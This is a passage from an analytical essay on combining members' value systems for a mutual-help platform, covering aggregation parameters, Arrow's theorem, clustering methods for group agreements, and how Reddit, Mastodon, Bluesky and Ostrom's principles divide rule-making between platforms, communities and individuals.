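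Abia and colleagues recommend *p* = 1 when people's values are fairly similar, when minorities are already well represented, or when a small group only wants to sabotage the process. They recommend *p* = ∞ when a decision matters greatly to a minority and little to anyone else, such as replacing stairs with ramps. They suggest that intermediate settings could compensate for uneven participation, for instance when richer residents are more likely to take part than poorer ones.

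These are sensible aims, but *p* is a poor tool for most of them. It gives extra influence to people with unusual values, who may not be the people who are poor, disabled or absent. If the rich are overrepresented, the owner can give each poorer participant a larger *w*, as pollsters do with unbalanced samples. Everyone can see what this correction does, and it doesn't also give a member who hates immigrants more influence for being far from the majority. In the ramp example, a high *p* would help wheelchair users only if their value systems were also unusual. Asking how much each person would gain or lose would be more reliable.

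The members could also choose *p* themselves. Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate it from how egalitarian the members say they are. Their test on 23 countries in the European Social Survey gave a *p* of 2.5. Ten of the countries were closer to the resulting value system than to any of four alternatives. Seven were closest to the alternative from the transition point, a *p* of 2.2, so the two value systems can't have differed much. The transition point did better in seven of eight tests that used invented data about how egalitarian each country was.

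One difficulty with this approach is that combining people's opinions about *p* already requires a value of *p*. Trevorrow and Ajmeri deal with this by trying many values and averaging the results. Someone in a minority can also gain influence by pretending to be an egalitarian, and the experiment assumes that nobody does. Finally, the survey question was about whether differences in living standards should be small, and a person can want incomes to be more equal without wanting Georgia and Czechia to determine the result for everyone else.

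### When the same word means opposite things

Abia and colleagues have a more basic objection to combining interpretations. Two people may both rank security first, while one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. The combined value system will also rank security first, but its interpretation of security will be somewhere between the two and may match nobody's. Neither person is represented, even though the system keeps their top priority. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies* makes the related point that people's priorities can't be compared without a shared understanding of the values.

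On the mutual-help platform, the two-step method could count the patients' concern for fairness in favour of a rule they think harms it. Suppose members are judging the limit of one request a month for people who never volunteer. The 200 neighbours give fairness a weight of 0.4 and think the limit promotes it, at 0.8. The 40 patients give fairness a weight of 0.9 and think the limit harms it, at −0.8. With *p* = 2, the combined interpretation is (200 × 0.8 − 40 × 0.8) / 240, or about 0.53. The combined weight is (200 × 0.4 + 40 × 0.9) / 240, or about 0.48. Fairness therefore adds 0.53 × 0.48, or about 0.26, to the limit's score.

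If the patients had cared no more about fairness than the neighbours do, the combined weight would have been 0.4 and the contribution only 0.21. By caring more about fairness, the patients strengthened the case for a rule they consider unfair. The error comes from combining people's weights separately from what they mean by the value. Multiplying each member's two figures before averaging would give 0.32 for each neighbour and −0.72 for each patient, with an average of 0.15.

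Dietrich and List show that this kind of inconsistency is common when a group combines its judgements on connected questions one at a time. In their example, three experts estimate a country's number of workers, its output per worker and its total output. Each expert's figures are consistent, but the group's medians are not. The median number of workers multiplied by the median output per worker is €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. Averages have the same problem.

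Abia and colleagues suggest several ways around the objection. One is to leave a value out of the combined system if people interpret it too differently, although this could remove the values people care most about. Another is to divide the value, for example into "public security" and "personal security", so that people on opposite sides of the gun debate can rank different things. They also suggest giving everyone a single definition when views are opposed. But defining security as fewer guns settles the dispute in favour of one side, so this works only if people accept the definition first. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, a shorter version of the same work, therefore advise reconciling opposed views before combining anything.

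Their most promising proposal is "minimal decision divergence". The owner would look for a value system that leads to decisions as close as possible to those each member's own value system would lead to, rather than one that resembles everyone's. This would make it harder to count the patients' concern for fairness in favour of the limit. The method is only a proposal so far, and the calculation gets harder as the number of possible decisions grows. On a platform with three or four options for a rule, though, the owner could ask the members about the options directly and might not need a combined value system.

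### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow as proof that no fair method of combining opinions exists. The theorem, from 1951, is narrower than that. It concerns methods that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such method can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
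- The collective order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem applies to the platform if members only rank their values. Suppose three members rank privacy first, solidarity second and safety third, while two rank solidarity first, safety second and privacy third. Solidarity has an average position of 1.6 and privacy 1.8, so solidarity comes first. Now suppose the last two members move safety to the bottom. Privacy's average improves to 1.4 while solidarity's stays at 1.6, so privacy comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two matters more. This breaks the second condition, and other methods that combine rankings will break at least one of the three, whatever value of *p* they use.

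Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out combining weights. Averaging the members' weights for privacy and their weights for solidarity meets all three conditions, if we read the conditions as applying to weights. This is possible because weights show how much more one value matters than another, which rankings leave out. Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to allow for such information and for comparisons between people.

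But the extra information is useful only if members mean the same thing by the same number. If one member gives privacy 0.6 after careful thought and another gives 0.6 to anything mildly important, the average of their scores has little meaning. Dietrich and List give the example of earthquake severity, where averaging experts' estimates would be meaningless if the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale were arbitrary. The median is safer here because it only requires ordering the scores from low to high.

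The theorem also doesn't rule out good methods for particular kinds of question. Many of a platform's rules contain a number, such as how many requests a member may make each month. If each member has a favourite number and likes others less the further they are from it, their preferences are single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the median favourite will then beat or tie with every other option in a majority vote, and the owner can find it without knowing anyone's value system.

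### Talking before calculating

Abia and colleagues also consider finding a common value system by discussion. A calculation is quick and gives the same result every time from the same data, but it imposes that result on people. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues similarly object that the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues doesn't let members reject the agreement it produces. In a discussion, people can compromise voluntarily, and they may discover arguments they had overlooked. A small municipality that can't afford a detailed survey could still convene a panel of residents.

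Discussions take time, and a different group or chairperson might reach a different conclusion. Members may suppress doubts to keep the peace, or push one another towards more extreme views. The Delphi method, which organisations use for forecasting, reduces some of these problems. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again over several rounds. A patient who wouldn't contradict a popular neighbour at a meeting might do so on an anonymous form.

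The best reason to talk first is that people often need to agree on what they disagree about. Abia and colleagues cite research suggesting that discussion can help people agree on the terms of a dispute even when it doesn't settle it, and that this makes their opinions easier to combine. The neighbours and the patients might agree, for instance, that "balanced give and take" and "help according to need" are two different values. Each member could then give both a weight, and the combined weights would at least refer to the same values for everyone.

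They might also agree that the monthly limit should depend on how much a member can help. They would then disagree only about a number, which a median could settle. If they keep using "fairness" for two incompatible ideas, a more sophisticated formula won't help, and the owner has to ask whether the two communities need a single value system.

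## When should a system keep several value systems instead of one?

The neighbours and the patients could each keep their own value system. Abia and colleagues suggest looking for several agreements when people's interpretations fall into distinct clusters, because a single agreement might represent nobody. Two methods from 2026 are designed to find such groups automatically, which would help an owner whose members don't divide neatly into communities.

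### Groups that form by negotiation

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues treat each member as an agent in a network. The groups form in five steps.

1. Each agent states its value system as a table of scores and a set of weights. It also states two limits, one for how far it will concede on the scores and one for the weights.
2. Two agents get a link if their scores and their weights are both close enough. "Close enough" means closer than the stricter of the two agents' limits.
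3. Each agent moves a little towards the agents it has links with, and a little back towards its own original view.
4. The method checks the distances again. Links break between agents that are now too far apart, and new ones form between agents that have come close enough.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the agents settle. Those that still have a link, directly or through others, end up with the same value system, which is their group's agreement.

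The rule for step 3 is:

*X*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = P[*X*ᵢ(*t*) + ε Σ (*X*ⱼ(*t*) − *X*ᵢ(*t*)) + α(*t*) ∇*u*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ(*t*))]

Here *X*ᵢ(*t*) is agent *i*'s table of scores after *t* rounds. The sum Σ covers every agent *j* linked to *i*, and the small number ε sets how far *i* moves towards them. The term ∇*u*ᵢ points in the direction that would satisfy agent *i* fastest, back towards its original scores. Its strength α(*t*) shrinks over time, so members of a group eventually converge on the same scores. P moves any result outside the permitted range back into it. The same rule applies to the weights.

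An agent's satisfaction with a proposed score *x* is −((*x* − own score) / (1 − *w*))², where *w* is the weight the agent gives to the value. Satisfaction is highest, at zero, when the group adopts the agent's own score, and it falls faster as *x* moves away from that score for agents that give the value more weight.

The paper's four friends, who scored a private car and car sharing from 1 to 7, illustrate this.

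| | Friend 1 | Friend 2 | Friend 3 | Friend 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the car's safety | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight given to safety | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Loss if the group's score is one point away | 1.6 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The second and third friends give the same score, but a one-point concession costs the second friend three times as much.

The paper's example stops before the friends form groups, but the rest can be worked out. Measured as the straight-line distance between their full tables of scores, the third and fourth friends are closest, at 4.7. The second and third are 6.6 apart, the second is 8.1 from both the first and the fourth, and the first and fourth are 14.7 apart. Suppose everyone will concede up to 7 on the scores and 0.5 on the weights. The third friend then connects the second and fourth, who are too far apart to link directly, so these three form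 a group and choose car sharing. The first friend stays alone and drives.

If everyone would concede up to 15, all four friends would reach one agreement, and car sharing would score higher on every value. The first friend, who gave car sharing 1 out of 7 throughout, would have to accept that agreement. If nobody would concede more than 4, each friend would keep a separate value system.

### Dutch residents and European countries

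Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 residents from the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation and on 36 countries in the European Values Study, the sources used earlier to test a single combined value system. They gave every participant the same limits, based on how far apart the participants were. At the strictest setting, only a quarter of pairs were within the limit on scores, and only a quarter were within the limit on weights.

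| Limit on concessions | Groups of residents | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of pairs are within it | 45 | 11 |
| Half of pairs are within it | 8 | 2 |
| Three quarters of pairs are within it | 3 | 1 |
| The largest distance between any pair | 1 | Not tested |

They considered eight groups of residents the best compromise between fitting people well and keeping the result easy to understand. The groups' priorities differed so much that turning the municipality into a sustainable energy supplier for the whole country came first for one group and last for another. A single ranking would have hidden this disagreement. But the paper doesn't give the groups' sizes, so either of these two could be a large part of the population or a handful of people.

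One group of countries was mostly Western European and the other mostly Eastern European, with Italy and Portugal in the Eastern group. Each group's agreement includes scores for parenthood by homosexual couples and for divorce, on a scale from −1 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

| | Parenthood, religious people | Parenthood, non-religious people | Divorce, religious people | Divorce, non-religious people |
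|---|---|---|---|---|
| More religious group (mostly Eastern) | −0.62 | −0.38 | −0.37 | 0.15 |
| Less religious group (mostly Western) | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

This table reverses the paper's labels, which appear to be wrong. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues assign the positive scores to the more religious group and say this group judges both actions more favourably. But in the country figures that Lera-Leri and colleagues published, the scores on all four questions are positive for Sweden, where 31% of people call religion important, and negative for Georgia, where 94% do. Anyone who used the agreements with the original labels would assign each group roughly the opposite of its views.

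Treating a country as a single agent also hides a great deal of disagreement. *DVMap* (2026) analysed the World Values Survey and found that answers within the United States varied widely on nearly half of the questions. For some kinds of values, religion, income or occupation predicted people's answers much better than their country did.

### How much of an improvement is it?

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that members are substantially more satisfied when each group has its own agreement than when everyone shares one. Some improvement is certain whatever the data, because a group can always keep the agreement that suits the whole population best and switch only to one that raises its members' total satisfaction.

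Even random groups would fit members' values slightly better than a single agreement. Suppose four members give privacy weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. If they all accept the average of 0.5, their squared gaps add up to 0.50. If 0.1 is paired with 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.9, and each pair uses its own average, the total is 0.49. Pairing 0.1 with 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.9 reduces it to 0.01. The method should therefore be compared with random groups, or with an ordinary clustering method that uses the same number of groups. The paper compares it only with the single-agreement method.

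The comparison also measures satisfaction with the formula that the new method maximises. That formula squares the gaps, whereas the "utilitarian" version of the older method minimises the gaps themselves, so even a single agreement designed for the new formula would have a higher total than the older one. At the strictest setting, the residents formed one large group and many much smaller ones, often of a single person. Anyone alone in a group gets a perfect score because the agreement doesn't have to accommodate anyone else.

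Limits on how far members will concede matter a great deal in principle, because they allow a member to refuse an agreement. In the experiments, the researchers varied these limits themselves and did not ask the residents how far they would concede.

The limits also don't fully protect members. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define the problem so that a group's agreement must stay within every member's limits, but the links between agents depend on their current positions, not their starting ones. Suppose five members with equal weights score a rule at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each will concede up to 1.5. Each is linked to the next, so all five can gradually meet at 3. The first and last members will then have conceded 2, which is more than they agreed to.

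Something like this may have happened to Portugal. By Lera-Leri and colleagues' figures, its scores are about 0.3 from the Western group's agreement and 1.0 from that of the group it joined. The limit was the median distance between countries, which is probably close to the average of 0.84. Portugal is more religious than most of the Western group, which helps explain its placement, but its people's views on parenthood and divorce are much closer to the Western group's. The owner could prevent such drift by comparing each final agreement with every member's original value system and letting members leave if the distance exceeded their limits.

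The satisfaction formula also gives some members far more influence than others. It divides by 1 − *w*, which is meant to protect people on the values they care about most, and then squares the result. A member who gives a value a weight of 0.94, as Georgia does for religiosity, therefore has about 70 times as much influence over its meaning as one who gives it 0.5. Among the 17 countries where most people call religion important, Georgia would have about half of the total influence over how the group interprets that value. Applying the formula to those countries gives a score of −0.61 for parenthood by homosexual couples, close to the paper's −0.62, while a plain average gives −0.51. On a platform, members could learn to exaggerate how much they care about a value to control what it means.

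Finally, people with similar value systems may want different rules. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues present the limits as a way to keep a group's decisions close to those its members would make. In the earlier example about who sees a request, members should prefer the wide audience if they give solidarity a weight above about 0.57. Members with weights of 0.56 and 0.58 have almost identical value systems but want opposite rules, while members with weights of 0.58 and 0.95 want the same one. If the owner has only one rule to decide, it would make more sense to group people by the rule they want than by their value systems.

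### The limit can create the groups

The method resembles older models of how opinions spread, in which people influence each other only if they already roughly agree. Two teams introduced such models independently in 2000 (Lorenz, 2007, *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*). In one version, each person has an opinion between 0 and 1, and pairs of people meet at random. If their opinions differ by less than a fixed limit, the opinions move closer together. Otherwise, they stay the same.

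Lorenz and Urbig (2007) explain in *About the Power to Enforce and Prevent Consensus by Manipulating Communication Rules* that the number of groups that survive is roughly 1 divided by twice the limit, rounded down. A limit of 0.1 gives about five groups and a limit of 0.2 about two. Above 0.3, simulations with 1,000 people nearly always end in consensus. Because these simulations start with opinions spread evenly at random, the limit creates the groups rather than revealing ones that already existed.

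The 2026 method has many more dimensions and pulls agents back towards their original views, so this formula doesn't apply to it, but the warning still does. Finding eight groups of residents does not show that Súdwest-Fryslân has eight kinds of resident, particularly as other limits gave 45, three or one. To test whether the groups are real, an owner could check whether the same people stay together across a range of limits, or whether the groups reappear in a second survey.

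The result can also depend on who talks to whom. Lorenz and Urbig proved that an organiser who knows everyone's opinion can sometimes produce a consensus at a much lower limit than random meetings would need. The organiser lines people up by opinion and repeatedly has each talk to the next. If people always split their differences equally, a limit of twice the largest gap between neighbouring opinions is enough. Within a certain range of limits, an organiser could either bring about a consensus or prevent one. For large groups, that range ends at about 0.5. Above that, nobody can prevent consensus as long as everyone stays in contact.

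Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues avoided this problem by letting every agent find every other agent in each round. But that gives up some of the privacy they claim for a decentralised method, in which agents share data only with their neighbours. If a platform instead recommended contacts to its members, whoever designed the recommendations would influence the number of agreements. Members should also know what else the groups might be used for. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the groups could help with targeted marketing or electoral campaigns, which people who answered a consultation on energy may not have expected.

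### Learning the groups from comparisons

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* instead assumes that the whole society shares one meaning for each value, and that groups differ only in how much weight they give each one. As in the earlier example of drivers choosing routes, the software learns a scoring formula for each value from comparisons. Here the comparisons are between behaviours, such as two ways of responding to a fire, and each agent also says which behaviour it prefers overall.

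The software learns several sets of weights from these overall preferences. It assigns each agent to the set that best predicts its preferences, adjusts the weights and the scoring formulas, then reassigns the agents. Meanwhile, it learns how someone with each set of weights would behave, and asks the agents about examples of that behaviour.

Two measures help decide how many groups to keep. Representativeness is the average share of an agent's comparisons that its group's weights predict correctly. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it is low if two groups are almost duplicates. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) introduced both measures in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. They point out that a society can have anything from one value system, the most concise description, to one for each person,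 the most representative.

The 2026 version minimises (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness), which favours more groups. Suppose two groups have a representativeness of 0.90 and a conciseness of 0.20, while five groups have 0.94 and 0.02. The formula gives 0.083 for two groups and 0.059 for five, so five is preferred. A standard alternative divides by conciseness alone, giving 0.5 for two groups and 3 for five, so two is preferred. The paper states that its formula puts representativeness first. An owner who copied the formula would also be putting representativeness first, perhaps without noticing.

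The researchers tested the method on two simulations, ten times each. They kept back half of each agent's original comparisons for testing, which is fairer than scoring a method on the data it learned from.

| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Professionalism, and proximity (saving lives at all costs) | Achievement (reaching the destination), safety, comfort |
| Simulated agents | 15 | 28 |
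| Different value systems among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Representativeness | 0.968 | 0.908 |
| Representativeness of the best rival method | 0.922 | 0.890 |
| Conciseness | 0.049 | 0.044 |

In the car simulation, about five groups predicted 91% of the preferences of agents with 14 different value systems, so a society may need far fewer value systems than it has members. But the most similar groups disagreed on only about 5% of comparisons, and sometimes two groups with different weights led to the same behaviour. The software also learned the meaning of comfort less accurately than the meanings of the other two values. Its scores for comfort matched only about 75% of the agents' judgements, compared with 88% or 89% for the others.

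All of these agents were simulated, and the researchers gave them a shared meaning for every value. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when meanings differ, as they would for fairness on uHelp. The method of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues handles this case better because it can separate people who interpret a value differently, even if they give it the same weight.

The 2025 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used real data on people's choices between train journeys, and examined whether the value systems it learned reflected the purpose of a trip, such as shopping or business. Differences in trip purpose raise a difficulty for both methods, since the same passenger may put speed first on Monday and cost first on Saturday. Permanently assigning each person to one group would misrepresent that passenger on one of those days.

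### When one answer is unavoidable

A platform can act on several value systems only if different rules can operate at the same time and each rule mainly affects the people who chose it. Otherwise, the owner needs a single decision, however many value systems the members have.

| Decision | Can different answers operate together? | Do the effects stay within each group? | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
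| Whether moderators remove rude posts | Yes | Yes, if only the group reads them | Several are possible |
| Who sees a request for help | Yes | Mostly | Several, or even one per member |
| Whether to buy a minibus or a tool library, with money for only one | No | No | One |
| Whether neighbours may answer patients' requests | No | No | One |
| What checks a person must pass to collect a child | Yes | No, the child and the school have no say | One, at least as a minimum |

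Moderation and visibility are the easiest cases, because software can apply one setting to the neighbours and another to the patients with almost no extra work, and a single compromise would be worse for both. How much freedom communities should have to use such settings is a political question, but they don't need to agree for technical reasons.

A shared budget is harder. The owner could divide it by the number of members, which would give the 40 patients a sixth of the money. If the budget is €30,000, their share is €5,000, which won't buy a minibus. The groups could instead take turns, or the owner could divide the money according to need. But they can't use two methods at once, so they still have to agree on one. Likewise, if the four friends want to travel together, they must choose one way to travel or give up the trip.

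Interactions between groups also need a single rule. Suppose the neighbours rate their helpers and the patients don't. If a neighbour drives a patient to hospital, the platform must either rate the driver or not. It could apply the rules of whichever community the request came from, but both communities would have to accept that arrangement.

Some decisions that seem divisible can't be split between groups. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a council could offer different energy policies in different areas if most residents of an area belonged to the same group. That might work for solar panels on houses. But the method groups people by their values, not by where they live, so next-door neighbours may belong to different groups. And one village can't decide whether the whole municipality will supply energy to the rest of the country.

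Even when only one option can be chosen, keeping separate value systems can show who would lose from it. Among the eight groups of residents, each of the six energy policies came first or joint first in at least two groups and last or joint last in at least one, so any choice would have disappointed someone. Energy storage and supplying the whole country each came last or joint last in only one group, while having residents generate their own energy did so in four. The council could start with the first two policies and ask the groups that ranked them last what would make them acceptable. Before choosing, it would also need to know how many people were in each group and how much they stood to lose.

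## How much should each community decide for itself?

A platform can let communities have different rules, whereas a council has to pick one energy policy. The neighbours can rate their helpers, for example, while the patients do without ratings. Platforms that allow this usually have three layers of rules. A common minimum binds every community, each community adds rules of its own, and each person chooses settings within the limits of both. Poblet and Sierra describe the first two layers on uHelp. The app's terms of use are the outer framework and require everyone to respect the law, morality and public order. The norms a community adopts for its own members are the inner framework.

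Having three layers doesn't settle much, because the neighbours who want to keep the hostel families out would say they respect morality too. The owner still has to decide which layer each decision belongs to.

### Profiles that carry rules

Osman and colleagues designed an architecture in which people and communities have the same kind of profile. Each profile contains data, such as whether a person owns a car or how many requests a member has made, and norms in if-then form. Building rules control where the contents come from, so each person can decide whether to let a phone report its location. Visibility rules control who sees the contents and in how much detail, so friends might see a person's street while strangers see only the city.

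Software on each person's device checks every action against the relevant norms. In the main example, Alice, a beginner at the racket sport padel, wants a playing partner for tonight who can drive her home.

1. Alice's device checks her request against the community's norms. One of them blocks anyone who has made five requests in a row without offering help. Alice has made three, so the request goes out to her friends.
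2. The request carries two norms of Alice's own. It should reach only people in her city, and only those with a car.
3. Each friend's device checks the community's norms again, in case someone has tampered with the sender's software. It then applies Alice's norms and its owner's.
4. The device notifies its owner or stays silent, and passes the request on to the owner's friends.

Fiona doesn't get the request because she has a private norm of ignoring requests from beginners, and Alice never finds out. Dave has a car and lives in the right city, but he keeps both facts private. His device doesn't notify him because Alice could work out where he was if he accepted. Ethan gets the request when he wakes from a nap and agrees to play.

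When norms conflict, community norms prevail within the community and personal norms prevail on a person's own device. This rule is practical, since nobody can force Fiona to read her messages, but it could also hide discrimination. If most drivers had personal norms of ignoring the hostel families, the families would get no lifts even if the community forbade discrimination. The owner would notice only by comparing how often different groups' requests get an answer.

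The design has no layer of norms above the community's own, and Osman and colleagues leave open how a community agrees on its norms. If the neighbours adopted a norm that blocked requests from the hostel, the software would enforce it. A platform could set a common minimum by adding norms that every device checks first.

A minimum can also reserve a decision for the individual. Suppose the patients vote that every member should see every request. Under the conflict rule, the vote would override a patient who wanted only two friends to know. The minimum could prevent this by always letting members narrow the audience for their own requests.

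### Reddit, Mastodon and Bluesky

Three large social networks divide these decisions in different ways.

| | Reddit | Mastodon | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the minimum | The company, for all communities | Nobody for the whole network; each server sets its own and may cut off others | The company, for everyone who uses its app |
| What communities decide | Their topic and most of their rules | Nearly everything on their own server | Little, though independent services can label posts and accounts |
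| What each person decides | Which communities to join | Which server to join | Which labelling services to use, and whether to hide what they label |
| What leaving costs | Little for one community; contacts and archive for the whole site | Posts stay behind, but followers can usually move | Posts and followers can move to another host, but many people still rely on the company's app |

On Reddit, volunteer moderators enforce community rules and the company's staff enforce platform-wide rules. In *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* (2025), Reddit says it lets communities make their own rules "on top of ours". Communities have considerable freedom to set rules that would not make sense for the whole site. According to *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English* (Velasco, 2026), the site's open-source community recently banned projects coded with AI and required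 everyone to write in English. Android Authority (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to check posts against moderators' written rules, and can remove posts automatically if the moderators allow it.

Reddit decides how far this freedom goes. It closed r/The_Donald, a large community of Donald Trump's supporters, while updating its hate speech policy, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Reddit bans r/The_Donald as it updates its policies about hate speech*. After moderators closed their communities in protest in 2023, the company stopped them from doing so at will. Tech.co's *Reddit Moderators Rebel Against a New Anti-Protest Policy* quotes its argument that public communities should remain open to everyone. Reddit later limited each moderator to five high-traffic communities, as *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* reported.

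A person who dislikes one Reddit community can leave with a click and start a rival in minutes, but it is much harder for a whole community to leave the site. TweakTown's *Reddit begins to clear house with the removal subreddit moderators* reports that Reddit removed the moderators of a men's fashion community after they tried to steer its members to Discord and Substack during the 2023 protest. The company kept the community's name, archive and list of subscribers.

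Mastodon is free software for running a small social network that can exchange posts with others. It is part of the Fediverse, which *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025) describes as a collection of connected servers that users create and manage themselves. A server's administrators can hide another server's posts from people who don't follow their authors, or cut off all contact with that server. When Gab, a network popular with the far right, adopted Mastodon's software in 2019, nobody could stop it, because anyone may use the code, but many servers blocked it. The organisation behind Mastodon requires the servers it recommends to newcomers to moderate actively against racism and give three months' notice before closing, among other things, but other servers can ignore these requirements.

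Members bear the consequences of these decisions even if they had no part in them. When two servers block each other, a person on one loses touch with friends on the other. They can move to a third server and bring most of their followers, but only if the old server is still running and allows the transfer.

Bluesky relies more on individual choice. Since 2024, anyone has been able to run a service that attaches labels, such as "rude" or "spoiler", to posts or accounts. Users pick the services they trust and decide whether to hide labelled posts, show a warning or ignore the label. The company's own moderation still applies to everyone in its app. Labels work well when people want to avoid seeing something. They would do little to protect a child at the school gate, because a dangerous helper hidden from one parent could still answer another.

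### What Reddit's moderators remove

An owner looking for a common minimum might start with the rules that very different communities already enforce. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) studied such rules using 2.8 million comments that moderators removed between May 2016 and March 2017 from the 100 English-language Reddit communities with the most removals.

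For each community, the researchers trained a program to distinguish removed comments from those that stayed up. They then ran all 100 programs on every removed comment to predict which communities would have removed it. Communities whose programs tended to agree formed six groups, and four communities were unlike any other. Three researchers then read samples of the comments and named the norm that each kind of comment seemed to break.

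| Who enforces the norm | Number of norms | Examples of what moderators remove |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all communities (at least 96 of the 100 programs agree) | 8 | Racist or homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, personal attacks, links to pornography, abuse and criticism of moderators |
| Some groups of communities | 21 | Jokes, personal anecdotes, comments that only say thank you, hostility towards Muslims and immigrants |
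| A single community | 15 | School-level theories on a science forum; arguing with the author of a post on a support forum |

These results are predictions about what moderators would do. The programs that made them averaged only 71.4% on a measure that combines how many removals a program catches with how often its predicted removals are right. The researchers also couldn't identify the norm behind 32 of the 100 topics they examined, partly because they saw the comments without the surrounding conversation. The overlap between communities is probably real, but the exact counts depend a lot on the method.

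Moderators also miss most of the comments that break widely shared norms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that they removed about one in twenty such comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. So a rule that nearly every community accepts may still give members little protection.

### Does shared enforcement justify a minimum?

Several of the eight norms, such as those against racist abuse, would belong in almost anyone's minimum. But the list also includes a norm against criticizing moderators. Although much of what moderators removed under this norm was abusive, Chandrasekharan and colleagues say most of it came from members unhappy with moderators' decisions, and they call the norm problematic. Moderators everywhere have an interest in silencing their critics, so their agreement on this norm is weak evidence that such criticism should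 be removed.

The list also omits things that a minimum might need. Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appeared as a norm violation in only one group, made up of three communities for sharing videos and pictures. This may be partly because software can recognise a slur more easily than a politely worded insult. Still, an owner who copied the list would protect moderators from criticism and do nothing specific for the hostel families.

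Another of the eight norms concerns opposing views about Trump. Communities with this norm removed comments that opposed their own side, which meant support for Trump in some communities and attacks on him in others. A minimum based on this norm would require a new community to suppress dissent without specifying which opinions count as dissent.

Communities may also share rules for reasons unrelated to the rules' merits. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, traced the rules of 2,281 Reddit communities from 2011 to 2023. Communities adopted more rules as they grew, regardless of what other communities did. They also tended to adopt the rules of communities on similar topics, and rules about staying on topic spread between communities with the same moderators. After Reddit redesigned the site in 2018, many communities wrote formal rules at about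 the same time. If one moderator brings the same rule to ten communities, its adoption doesn't show that each community independently judged it to be good.

The agreement still has some value. Van Koevering and colleagues found that communities copied some kinds of rule and resisted others, which suggests that moderators think about what they adopt. Wide enforcement also shows that a rule can work in many settings. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest using the shared norms as defaults for new communities. This is more modest than making them a minimum, because a community can change a default that doesn't suit it. A rule that binds communities against their will needs a moral argument, such as the claim that everyone affected by a rule deserves consideration.

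### The case for self-rule

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument for letting communities differ. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that no single society would be best for people as different as Moses, Picasso and Elizabeth Taylor. His utopia is a framework in which people may found, join and leave communities, and nobody may force their own ideal on anyone else. A community can be much stricter than a government should be, because its members chose it. A central authority would stop communities from attacking each other and protect their members' right to leave.

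Nozick also argued that nobody knows enough to design the best community in advance. People have to try different arrangements, abandon those that fail and copy those that work. On the mutual-help platform, the neighbours could try the limit on requests while the patients tried the rota, and a third community could learn from both.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends even wider toleration in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), where he compares a free society to a sea with many islands. He argues that an association may run its affairs in ways that outsiders find unjust, provided its members are free to leave. Kukathas gives great weight to conscience, since people suffer badly when others force them to live in ways they believe are wrong. He also fears concentrated power. An owner with the power to overrule the neighbours for a good reason can also use it to overrule the patients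 for a bad one, and a mistake imposed on every community does more damage than a mistake made by one.

Both arguments seem to allow the neighbours to refuse the hostel families, because freedom to associate includes freedom not to. The families could found their own group, but new arrivals with few cars and no local contacts would have little help to exchange. This is a problem because, in Nozick's own model, an association admits people only if its existing members gain more from them than they give up. Those gains can include the pleasure of someone's company or of being generous, but people who need a lot of help are still at a disadvantage.

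### Ostrom's principles

The political economist Elinor Ostrom defended self-rule with evidence from groups that had managed shared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems well for generations. Many economists had expected such groups to exhaust these resources unless a government or private owner took control. In 1990, Ostrom published eight principles that helped to explain the groups' success. Poblet and Sierra treat help as a shared resource of this kind and assess uHelp against each principle.

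| Principle | uHelp in 2020 |
|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | Only a community's members receive its requests |
| Rules fit local conditions, and burdens match benefits | Nobody has to volunteer, and good helpers earn more trust |
| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Not yet possible |
| Monitors are users, or answer to them | Software does much of the monitoring |
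| Penalties start small and increase | Trust falls gradually after bad ratings |
| Disputes have a quick, cheap remedy | None yet |
| Outside authorities respect the right to organise | Any user can start a community |
| Large systems govern themselves in nested layers | Poblet and Sierra consider this irrelevant to small communities for now |

A driver who is taking one patient to hospital can't take another, but each new member may also bring a new driver, so help, unlike fish, need not run short as a community grows.

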